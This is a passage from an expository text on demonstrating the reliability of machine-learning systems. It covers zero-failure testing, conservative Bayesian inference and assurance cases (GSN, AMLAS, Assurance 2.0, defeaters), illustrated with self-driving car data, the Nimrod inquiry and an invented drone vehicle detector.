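Some failures are so serious that an acceptable rate is far below 0.1%. Crashes on American roads, for example, killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Kalra and Paddock used the zero-failure rule to calculate that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

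That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, since (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96. That would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. A few million miles can support claims about injuries and ordinary crashes, which are more common. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety from fatal crashes before the cars go on sale.

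Commercial fleets have since become much larger. Waymo, an American driverless-taxi company, had covered about 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. It reported 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 94% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 50. This is strong evidence of a large difference if the human benchmark is fair. But Waymo accumulated most of these miles while carrying passengers, so those miles could not have informed the original decision to let the cars drive alone.

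The miles driven in a single city are still too few to assess the rarest outcomes. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2. If its cars were as dangerous as human drivers there, they would still have had about a 30% chance of having no such crashes. The evidence is better for less severe crashes, which are common enough to show a statistically significant reduction.

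Armed forces have far fewer trials to draw on. To show that an attack drone targets a civilian vehicle in fewer than one in 10,000 attacks, a defence ministry would need almost 30,000 independent attacks without such an error. At 40 attacks per two-week exercise, that would take about 29 years of continuous exercises. Stored images and simulation can provide enough trials, but the claim then depends on how well they represent real attacks.

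### Adding what is known before the test

The zero-failure rule ignores what engineers knew about a system before the test. Bayesian statistics uses that knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior. Armed forces are interested because they already hold several kinds of evidence about most systems. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes work for the Pentagon's operational test office on Bayesian methods that combine contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests with simulation results.

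Few people can justify a complete prior. An assessor may have good reason to be 90% sure that the failure rate is below some target, but no reason to choose one curve over another for the remaining 10%. When a test produces few or no failures, that choice can determine the conclusion.

Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others, requires the assessor to specify only the part of the prior they can defend. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) have the assessor state a target failure rate ε, the prior probability θ that the system meets it, and a lower limit on the failure rate any such system could achieve. Many priors fit these statements, so the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim and reports that confidence.

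For a claim that the failure rate is at most p, where p is higher than ε, the worst case after n trials without a failure is easy to describe. All the favourable belief sits at ε, the worst rate that still meets the target. All the doubt sits just above p, where the claim is barely false and a clean record is hardest to tell from that of a good system. The resulting confidence is:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

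Suppose the claim is a failure rate of at most 1% and the engineers aimed for 0.1%. The number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence depends heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence that the target is met (θ) | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |
| Zero-failure rule, no prior | 299 |

In this example, the method saves trials only if θ is above about 56%. The comparison is also loose, because Bayesian confidence is the probability that the claim is true, given the assessor's beliefs and the results, while the confidence in the zero-failure rule limits how often a bad system would pass.

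Zhao and colleagues find that an assessor who starts out 90% confident that a driverless car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to claim that it is as safe as they are. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* likewise finds that high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount.

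The prior reduces the number of trials needed, so the evidence behind θ needs as much scrutiny as the test. In the example above, the assessor was already 90% confident before the test, and the 83 trials raise that only to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the share of similar systems that passed similar checks and proved, after long use, to be as safe as people had believed. They also accept evidence from simulation and from verifying simple safety mechanisms that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. Salako and Muhammad add independent tests, robustness analyses and structured interviews with experts. If several values of θ are defensible, they advise calculating the result for each.

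Engineers who assess a conventional protection system can sometimes argue that careful design has left no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rejects that assumption for self-driving cars because their software relies on imperfect machine learning. Military assessors face a further problem because few comparable systems have a published combat record, and some of those performed far worse at the front than in trials. A prior of 90% would be hard to defend for a new target-recognition system, but it might be easier to defend for a simple mechanism that prevents the system from firing outside a set area.

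The method cannot support a claim of a lower failure rate than the target. If the assessor states reasons to believe the rate is as low as 0.1%, but none to believe it is lower, no number of trials without a failure will support a claim of 0.01%.

Failures also greatly increase the mileage needed. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim that a fleet's fatality rate is about 20% lower than the human rate, and suppose that the fleet has had 43 deaths. Classical statistics requires about 5 billion miles to support the claim, while the conservative method requires 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence.

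Confidence also depends on the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad show that after a single known false alarm, worst-case confidence can drop to zero and stay there no matter how many successes follow. This happens when the assessor cannot rule out that a good classifier would almost never raise a false alarm, because one false alarm is then overwhelming evidence that this classifier is not a good one. If the assessor can defend a minimum rate for each type of error, confidence can recover, although in one of their examples this took about a thousand times as many successes as were needed in an analysis that combined misses and false alarms. Records that give only the total number of failures can therefore make a system look better than it is, so testers should log the two types separately.

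### When the field differs from the test

Every interval in this section assumes that the field will present the same mixture of targets, weather, operators and enemy tactics as the test. The calculations account only for random variation within that mixture. If the field mixture is different, more trials give a narrower interval around the wrong number. The design effect adjusts for trials that repeat the same conditions, so it does not correct for conditions the test left out.

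Doubt about a new location can greatly increase the testing needed there, even when the old results are excellent. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, which is enough to claim human-level safety there. To make the same claim for City B, an assessor who is 99% sure that City B is no more dangerous for the car needs another 19 million miles there, while one who is only 80% sure needs 170 million. The second figure is higher than the total for City A because the assessor has a strong prior for the car's safety in City A but can rely only on a comparison between the cities for City B. An army that moves a system from a training area in Germany to a front with an active enemy would struggle to justify even 80% confidence.

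Testers can calculate how much an untested condition might matter. Suppose the detector's recall is between 87% and 92% in the tested conditions, but 20% of vehicles in the field will appear in conditions nobody has tested. Recall in those conditions could be anything from 0 to 100%, so overall recall could be anywhere from about 70% to 94%. A million more images from the tested conditions might establish that recall there is exactly 90%, but the overall range would still be 72% to 92%. A few dozen independent trials in the untested conditions would narrow the range much more.

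## Building an assurance case around one claim

In an assurance case, whoever makes a claim explains how they dealt with doubts that confidence intervals do not cover, such as whether testers used the right software, flew over the right kind of terrain or counted the right thing. This lets someone who was not at the tests check each step from the evidence to the claim.

### From safety cases to assurance cases

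Assurance cases grew out of safety cases, in which the people responsible for a hazardous system argue that it is acceptably safe to operate. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links the idea to British disasters, notably the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) credits the theory to researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard, who in the 1990s built on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal argument.

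New British systems in defence, nuclear power and rail now need a safety case before approval. For defence projects, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* sets out the procedure, from starting the case to reviewing it periodically. Engineers have since applied the method to other properties, such as security, and use the broader name "assurance case". That name suits the invented detector, whose main claim is about finding vehicles rather than safety.

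### Two notations

Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which came from Adelard, has three main elements. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a record, such as a test report. An argument explains how the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, leads to the claim above it. Adler and Klaes (2022) describe much the same structure in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* and stress that each step holds only if its assumptions hold.

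Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, was developed at the University of York and is the more widely used of the two. A GSN argument is a tree with the main claim, called a goal, at the top. A strategy describes how a goal is split into smaller goals, and each branch ends in evidence, which GSN calls a "solution". Context, assumptions and justifications have their own symbols at the side. A small diamond marks a goal that still lacks support, so a reader can find the gaps quickly. A black square on a link refers the reader to a separate argument for trusting that link or the item it leads to, for example an argument that a list of hazards is complete.

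The choice of notation matters less than the reasoning, and a numbered outline could hold the same argument. Hawkins thinks that existing notations are good enough and that bad safety cases come from how people use them.

### From the top claim down to the evidence

Hawkins recommends a six-step method by Tim Kelly, who helped develop GSN at York. The author writes the top claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it, and records the context and assumptions behind that strategy. The author then writes subclaims, repeats these steps until the subclaims are small enough to support directly, and finally attaches the evidence.

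Defining a claim's terms takes more work than it may seem. Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump that is "adequately safe for routine use". "Routine use" means use according to a particular user's guide, and "adequately safe" means that the maker has reduced each risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The detector's claim must likewise specify whether a wheeled troop carrier counts as an armoured vehicle, and how many trees make farmland more than "lightly wooded". Otherwise, the detector's maker and the army can both accept the claim and mean different things by it.

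The author can check a set of subclaims by asking whether they could all be true while the top claim was false. Suppose the detector's case has subclaims only about data, model performance and robustness. All three could be true and the detector could still fail because engineers had compressed the model to fit the drone's computer, so the case also needs a subclaim about integration.

Dstl expects an assurance case to contain evidence about the product, such as test results, and about the process that made it, such as records of how staff labelled the images. Process evidence is usually weaker, since a careful team can still produce a poor detector. Dstl also explains why evidence for AI is harder to fit together. In conventional software, engineers can trace a broad requirement through the design to a detail they can test, but they can't trace "find armoured vehicles" to any one coefficient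 in a learned component.

### Why the evidence supports the claim

Authors often attach a test report to a subclaim without further explanation. The reader also needs to know why the reported score on that test is a reason to believe the subclaim. Toulmin called this reason the warrant, and the support for it the backing.

Suppose the detector found 564 of the 600 vehicles, or 94%, that passed through the camera's view on 150 test flights. The subclaim is that recall is at least 90% over temperate farmland by day. A written warrant might be:

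> The 600 vehicles are a fair sample of those a patrol will meet over temperate farmland by day. The testers used version 1.0, and its developers had never seen the recordings. A vehicle counted as found only if the alert came early enough for an operator to act. Vehicles recorded on the same flight shared its weather and light, so the 600 carry as much information as about 460 independent ones. With that adjustment, recall is at least 90% at 95% confidence.

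If we assume four vehicles per flight and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect is 1.3 and the test data are equivalent to 460 independent vehicles. The lower limit for recall is then about 92%.

Any sentence in the warrant could be wrong without changing the 94% score. If all 150 flights took place in two dry weeks in July, the detector still found 564 vehicles, but that result poorly supports a claim about October. Weather records for the flights would be the backing for the warrant's first sentence, but a reviewer who sees only the score has no reason to ask for them.

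*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into a GSN template. The first claim is that the model meets a requirement on the test data. Separate claims are that those data are good enough to check the requirement in the place of use, that the test computer represents the operational one, and that testing was independent of development. The test score is direct evidence only for the first claim, so the others need different evidence.

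### York's method for learned components

The template is part of AMLAS, a method developed at York for assuring the safety of machine-learning components. Each of the method's six stages uses a template and the items below to produce a completed piece of the argument.

| Stage | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | safety requirements for the component |
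| 2. Requirements | the component's safety requirements | measurable requirements for the model; results of a check that they keep the original intent |
| 3. Data | the model's requirements | data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; a log of how the team made them; results of data checks |
| 4. Learning | the model's requirements; development and internal test data | a model; internal test results; a log of design decisions |
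| 5. Verification | the model and its requirements; verification data | verification results; a justification of the verification data |
| 6. Deployment | the model; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the hardware | a log of assumptions; results of hardware checks; an integration test plan and its results |

The team can return to an earlier stage at any time, for instance to collect more data after a failed test. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) requires the team to hide the verification data from developers, as the Department of Defense requires for its independent test sets.

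Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. In the first stage, the car's safety engineers require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. They also limit false detections to less than 1% of frames and errors in position to 1.2 metres. In the second stage, the team replaces these requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.

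Replacing the three original requirements with a mean average precision score needs its own justification, because the score combines all three kinds of error over many alert thresholds, while the car uses only one threshold. A detector could therefore score 0.90 and still miss a stop sign in more than 5% of frames. Paterson and colleagues accept that the team must show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements. The 2021 guidance is more cautious and warns against relying too much on any single measure.

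In the data stage, the team finds that its images come from Germany and removes signs that do not appear on British roads. It also adds synthetic images of heavy rain because it has too few real ones. After choosing a model, the team verifies it on data with an unusually large share of difficult scenes, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk. In the last stage, the team repeats the verification tests on the car's own computer, which stores the model's coefficients less precisely.

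AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning and does not cover large language models. It also assumes that somebody else has correctly identified the safety requirements for the whole system. York has separate guidance for that, called SACE. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS. Researchers have applied AMLAS to advice on treating sepsis, emergency braking for pedestrians and wildfire alerts. These studies show that people can use the method, but not that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues list how to choose precise measures for safety requirements as an open question.

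AMLAS is also limited to safety, and a drone's detector that misses half the tanks in a peacetime trial may endanger nobody. An army could still follow the same stages if it started from the needs of the mission.

### The American framework

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, April 2025) proposes a claims-based method for the US Department of Defense. The top-level claim is that the system does what its owners want, within its defined scope and throughout its life, "without introducing unacceptable risks". Safety, security, legal and performance evidence all go into the same case.

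Kapusta and colleagues want a single assurance case because a system can pass separate reviews and still be unsafe as a whole. In their example, a security team tests a robot's software for familiar weaknesses, and a safety board checks its mechanical reliability. Neither considers whether an enemy could make the robot move dangerously by placing a misleading pattern in front of its camera.

The work has three phases. In the first, developers describe the system and its mission, define its claims, decide what evidence and reviews each claim needs, and write an assurance plan. In the second, they repeatedly assess the system, fix problems and build the case, until the stakeholders named in the plan accept it. In the third, the owners monitor the fielded system and reassess it after major changes.

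AMLAS specifies the argument in much more detail than the American framework does. It supplies templates and names the documents that should support each branch, while the American framework leaves the methods, roles and acceptable levels of risk to each programme. AMLAS could provide the part of an American case that concerns a supervised model. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can apply the American framework.

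Under their definition, a system is "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. Developers set the criteria by which those stakeholders express their confidence. A system could become "assured" based on a poor argument if the reviewers want the system badly or do not understand the evidence.

### A case for the invented detector

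The top claim, as stated at the start, is that the detector achieves at least 90% recall and no more than two false alarms per flying hour over temperate farmland by day, for twelve months. A compact assurance case could support this claim with five subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Data:** the test flights represent temperate farmland by day, and the developers have not seen the recordings | weather, height and terrain records for 150 flights; a log of who opened the files | patrols will fly where planners expect |
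| **Model performance:** recall and false alarms meet the claim | 564 of 600 vehicles found; 66 false alarms in 60 hours | staff labelled the recordings correctly |
| **Robustness:** recall is at least 70% in each of five difficult conditions | 60 extra vehicles in each condition; the worst result was 51 of 60, under nets | enemy nets resemble the test nets |
| **Integration:** running on the drone does not lower performance | the same recordings replayed on the drone's computer; live flights over parked vehicles | production drones match the test drone |
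| **Use:** trained operators keep the drone within its limits and notice its alerts | an exercise in which an ordinary unit found 36 of 40 vehicles | later units receive the same training |

The flight records support the data subclaim only if the testers compare them with the weather and terrain that patrols are likely to encounter. False alarms averaged 1.1 per hour, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 1.4 if they occurred independently. That leaves some margin in case they clustered over farmyards.

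Unlike the main test, the robustness tests are meant to reveal a collapse in performance that the average might hide, so the testers should not add these results to the 94%. A result of 51 out of 60 supports a floor of 70%, even after the testers divide the 5% risk of error among the five conditions.

The exercise is weak evidence that the detector's recall is 90%, but if recall had dropped to 80% when soldiers used it, the detector would have had only about an 8% chance of doing so well. The exercise therefore supports the modest conclusion that ordinary use does not cause a large drop in recall.

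Nothing in the table supports the twelve-month period. The case depends on the assumption that the enemy's vehicles and camouflage will change little in a year, which is hard to justify in a war.

Small doubts about the subclaims can also add up to considerable doubt about the top claim. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of the five subclaims. If the doubts are unrelated, the assessor can be only about 77% sure that all five are true, because 0.95⁵ is about 0.77. If the doubts are related, the figure could be anywhere from 75% to 95%.

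### When the evidence supports only a narrower claim

If the evidence is too weak, the maker can gather more, improve the system or claim less. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, warns that poor evidence lets people claim more than their tests established.

Suppose the maker's first draft also covered flights over snow. The testers encountered only 12 vehicles in snow, and the detector found nine, which gives a 95% interval for recall of 43% to 95%. The maker cannot defend a claim of 90% recall from this result, so it removes snow from the operating domain. The army then has to find another means of reconnaissance for snowy conditions or pay for more winter tests.

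A test can sometimes show where a claim stops holding. Paterson and colleagues show an illustrative graph in which a sign detector meets its requirement until simulated fog reaches a level of 0.5. A maker could limit the claim to thinner fog, but someone would have to convert 0.5 into something an operator can judge, such as visibility in metres. An assumption can also become a rule for users. In an example from Adler and Klaes, an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, so the factory may have to restrict the clothes they wear.

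A maker may also need to state the expected mix of targets. About one vehicle in ten in the detector's main test was under a net. If recall is 85% under nets and 95% elsewhere, average recall on that test is 94%. Against an enemy who puts 60% of its vehicles under nets, the average drops to 89%, which is below the promised level.

Another option is to restrict the detector to cueing, in which an analyst checks the image at each alert before anyone acts on it. At harvest time, with tractors and combines in the fields, the detector might raise six false alarms an hour. Six wasted checks an hour may be tolerable, but six false reports to an artillery battery would not be. If the maker restricts the use this way, the testers also need evidence about the analysts, including how many false alerts they reject near the end of a shift. Cueing does little about missed vehicles if analysts look only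 at the places the detector flags.

After these changes, and with the period shortened because of the weak assumption about the enemy, the claim might become:

> For three months after release, over temperate farmland by day without snow or fog, version 1.0 alerts an analyst to at least 90% of armoured vehicles that are not under nets. The analyst checks every alert before anyone acts on it. The absence of an alert is not evidence that a field is empty.

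The maker should test this narrower claim on new flights, because removing conditions after seeing the results amounts to selecting the best scores. The army also has to decide whether a detector that meets only the narrower claim is still worth buying. If nearly all enemy vehicles are under nets, the detector could meet that claim and be almost no help.

### Arguments written to justify a decision

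Someone who has already decided to field a system can write an assurance case to defend that decision. The classic example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft that used no machine learning. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft without automatic fire suppression.

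In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. He called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave returned to the subject in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The ministry had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, and nobody at the Nimrods' home base helped write it. Officials approved it during a PowerPoint session even though 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly controlled. According to Hawkins, the review concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have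 prevented the loss.

The 30 years of flying were used as evidence without a sound warrant. By 2005 the aircraft were older and flying more intensively, so their record came from years when they were in better condition and used less heavily. They had also leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people came to treat the leaks as normal. A supplier could make the same mistake with a detector by citing years of good scores from earlier versions.

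Haddon-Cave's wider complaint was that military safety cases were often self-fulfilling. Their writers set out to argue that equipment was safe and did not examine how it might be unsafe. He had also seen GSN diagrams several yards long, and was wary of the notation because complexity can give false comfort. Nancy Leveson, an academic critic of safety cases, likewise warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

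Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases and called them "invaluable". He recommended shorter documents, written inside the armed forces with help from the people who fly and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases". He agreed with Kelly and John McDermid, also of York, that authors should argue that the risks are under control, since no system is absolutely safe and most enter service with limitations.

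Hawkins responds to the critics by changing the method. After writing each level of the argument, the team looks for reasons it might be wrong before going further. In the insulin pump example, the team finds reports of allergic reactions to the pump's materials, a danger missing from the list on which the whole argument rested. The method should help a team that wants to find problems, but one under pressure to deliver could list only challenges it knows how to answer. Dstl advises reviewers to treat a lack of negative evidence as a warning sign that the team probably hasn't looked hard enough.

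Wilkinson, replying to Leveson, disputes the suggestion that industry likes safety cases because they are an easy option, arguing that they are demanding because they make companies take more responsibility. That answers the charge about motives, but a company can work hard on a case and still be biased.

Little empirical evidence exists to settle the argument. Habli and colleagues found hardly any serious research on whether the money spent on a safety case would do more good elsewhere. The main study of whether safety cases are effective relied on existing literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Reports from successful large projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Habli and colleagues all work at York, where GSN began, so they have little reason to understate the evidence. They point out that controlled studies are hard to run because no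 company wants to pay to assure the same system twice. They also note that most other safety activities lack such evidence.

The usual alternative is a detailed standard that tells engineers which safety measures to apply. Such a standard would leave a supplier less freedom to construct a convenient argument, but it is difficult to write one for learned components. Adler and Klaes explain that the strictest level in a common industrial standard corresponds to a failure rate between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 demands. Models for common classification tasks typically make errors in between one in ten and one in 1,000 cases, even after developers apply many good practices. Such standards also do not define how effective each software measure has to be, so there is no agreed way to decide which measures for machine learning would be equivalent.

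## Challenging whether the evidence is sufficient

The person who writes an assurance case explains why a claim should be true, and a reviewer looks for reasons why it might be false. Reviewers can spend much of their effort just finding the argument. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to search that much material for the reasoning may end up commenting mostly on how the case is presented.

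The standard for Goal Structuring Notation recommends four review steps, in order of difficulty. The reviewer first traces how each claim connects to its evidence, then looks for structural errors, such as circular reasoning or unsupported claims. Third, the reviewer checks that the wording is complete and unambiguous. In the last step, the reviewer tries to defeat the argument, which takes the most knowledge of the system.

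### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. *Eliminative Induction* (2013), by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates the three kinds with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater, such as Tweety being a penguin, is a reason why the claim is false. An undermining defeater, such as Tweety being a bat, is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim doesn't follow from the evidence even if the evidence is true, such as Tweety belonging to a species that flies but being too young to do so.

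The invented detector's case rests mainly on a test in which it found 564 of 600 vehicles, or 94%, and the claim is at least 90% recall over temperate farmland by day. A reviewer might raise one defeater of each kind:

- **Rebutting:** an army unit flew the same version over farmland in October, and the detector found only 120 of 160 vehicles, or 75%. A detector with 90% recall would almost never do so badly.
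- **Undermining:** the staff who counted the 600 vehicles had the detector's alerts on their screens. They may have overlooked vehicles that the detector also missed. If there were 60 of these, recall in the test was 564 ÷ 660, or 85%.
- **Undercutting:** the count is right, but all 600 vehicles belonged to the army's own fleet. The enemy's vehicles have different shapes, and the detector may be worse at finding them.

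Each problem calls for a different response. If the October result is correct, the maker has to improve the detector or claim less. If the count was faulty, the staff only need to repeat it, and the new figure might still be 94%. Repeating the test on the same vehicles would not fix the third problem, even with a careful count.

### Eliminating reasons for doubt

Goodenough and colleagues base their method, eliminative argumentation, on defeaters, which are reasons for doubting a claim. The method draws on Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that people can establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. A team lists the defeaters for a claim, breaks them down into more specific ones, and removes as many as it can with evidence or argument. On this view, a successful test matters only because of the doubts it removes.

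Goodenough and colleagues use the example of a medical device's keypad, whose markings are claimed to be unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and logs of trial use contained no user errors. The researchers list six reasons why this evidence might not be enough. The experts may have reviewed an old design or done the review badly, and the logs may be inaccurate. There may have been too few trials, or the users or the conditions of use may have been untypical. The team rules out the first four doubts but not the last two, so its confidence in the claim is "four out of six", written 4|6.

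Applied to the detector, the method might begin with these seven challenges:

| Challenge | Kind | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A unit's detector found only 120 of 160 vehicles in October | rebutting | recordings and weather records showing that the flights fell outside the claim, for instance because of fog |
| Staff could see the alerts while they counted vehicles | undermining | a new count of some flights by people who cannot see the alerts |
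| The supplier tested a different version from the one it delivers | undermining | matching digital fingerprints of the two model files, and the same answers from a production drone |
| The test report leaves out some flights | undermining | range records that account for every launch |
| The developers trained the model on recordings of the same farms | undercutting | results for farms that appear nowhere in the training data |
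| All the test vehicles were the army's own | undercutting | trials with captured enemy vehicles or accurate replicas |
| The enemy will change its camouflage within twelve months | undercutting | none before fielding, though a shorter claim would reduce the doubt |

If the maker answers the challenges about the count, the version, the missing flights and the farms, the score is 4|7. This does not mean the claim has a 57% chance of being true. If the October result stands, the claim is false, however many other doubts the maker has removed.

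The score also depends on how people divide up their doubts. If a reviewer splits the challenge about versions into one about the model and one about the drone's computer, and the maker answers both, 4|7 becomes 5|8 although nobody has learned anything. A thorough search for doubts can also make a case look worse. One team might list three easy doubts and answer them all, scoring 3|3, while another lists 20 and answers 17, scoring 17|20. The second team probably knows its system better. Goodenough and colleagues accept that the total is "not so interesting" and advise looking at the doubts that remain.

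A perfect score also does not rule out a doubt that nobody has thought of. A team could go on raising doubts forever, but in practice it stops when no further doubt seems credible, and another reviewer may disagree about when that is.

This lets a team manipulate a review by listing only weak challenges. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn that poor records make this easier and can create false confidence. From a survey of 46 papers, they derived 16 criteria for documenting a challenge, or "defeater". A reviewer should be able to see, for example, who raised it and with what expertise, which version of the system it concerned, where it applies, what risk remains and what would reopen the question. Gohar and colleagues also want teams to keep rejected challenges. If someone at the detector's maker dismissed the October flights because of fog, a later reviewer could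 check the weather records. The researchers tried the format on two systems but have not yet tested whether reviewers who use it find more faults.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby first set out their method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It keeps the usual positive argument, in which evidence supports a claim, and adds a systematic search for defeaters. A finished case must provide "indefeasible" justification. They explain in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that this means the team has considered reasonable objections so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision.

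They allow only five kinds of step in an argument. An author can make a vague claim precise, replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another, split a claim into parts, calculate a value, or draw a claim from evidence. For example, the author might use a replacement step to infer the detector's performance on the drone's own computer from its performance on a laboratory computer. Except in steps that draw on evidence, the smaller claims should guarantee the larger one. If they only suggest it, something is missing, and the author should try to say what.

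*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) illustrates the search for defeaters with a newly installed electric light. The case claims that the light is in order because the bulb, switch and wiring are in order. A reviewer objects that all three could work today and fail soon. The objection is fair, so the electrician has to state how long the light should last and support that claim too. The detector's case has the same kind of gap because it doesn't support its twelve-month period.

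A doubt can start as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The reviewer attaches it to the suspect part of the argument, and software then marks that part, and every claim that depends on it, as unsupported. Somebody has to investigate. If the doubt is justified, the team changes the argument or the system. If it is mistaken, the team records why, so that the next reviewer with the same worry can find the answer. The team can also accept the doubt as a residual risk and explain in writing why its likelihood and consequences are tolerable.

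The case is incomplete until one of these has happened to every defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to the most advanced AI models and recommends dealing with the most significant defeaters first. For the detector, the first to address would be the October flights, because they could show that the claim is false.

Assurance 2.0 and eliminative argumentation share most of their tools and differ mainly in where the argument starts. In an eliminative argument, the team tries to refute the statement that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer to argue directly that it is safe, but they allow negative arguments wherever these help counter confirmation bias. A positive argument lets a reader see why the claim should hold, even if the team's list of doubts is poor, but its authors can become attached to it, as happened with the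 Nimrod's safety case.

Indefeasible justification is a very high bar for a learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a team writing a case for an existing system may be unable to find reasons why a machine-learning component should have the claimed property, because such components lack the structure and design that could supply those reasons. The detector's maker can only report that recall was high in tests and argue that conditions in use will resemble those in the tests. With an active enemy, it is hard to believe that no credible new information could change that conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the alternative of designing the rest of the system so that it places little or no trust in the component.

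### Putting a number on confidence

Many researchers have tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a whole case. Some use Bayesian networks, in which an assessor enters probabilities for the evidence and sets rules for how each item affects the claims above it. Others use Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an assessor put, for example, 70% on a claim being true and 10% on its being false, and leave the other 20% uncommitted.

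The main critique of these methods is a NASA study by Graydon and Holloway (2016), *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, which Bloomfield and Rushby summarise. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals, of which five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, and two used other methods. They altered the proposals' own published examples and found that every method could give implausible results.

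Suppose, for example, that an assessor averages the confidence in the detector's five subclaims. Four are at 95%, but the fifth, on model performance, is at zero because the reviewer found that the developers had trained the model on the test recordings. The average is still 76%, so an official with a pass mark of 75% would approve the detector without any valid evidence of its recall.

Graydon and Holloway also knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used them. Proponents usually presented one example with a plausible answer rather than running a controlled experiment or studying past cases. One such example is weak support, because a method that fails badly on some cases can still do well on an example its inventor chose.

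Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the results were disappointing. They suspect that the methods fail because they use one number both to judge whether the argument is sound and to measure how strong it is. Under Assurance 2.0, people first judge soundness as a yes-or-no question, and calculate probabilities only for cases that pass. The detector's case would then fail because of the contaminated test before anyone calculated an average. This answers the invented example well but does not yet fully answer the NASA study, because in the May 2024 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby still only intended to try their own method on Graydon and Holloway's examples.

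Their method also produces strange figures, in which gathering more evidence seems to weaken the case. Suppose that every claim depends on four others and that the assessor is 99% sure of each item at the bottom. If the assessor multiplies these probabilities, confidence is 96% with one level, 85% with two, about half with three and under 8% with four, when the case rests on 256 items.

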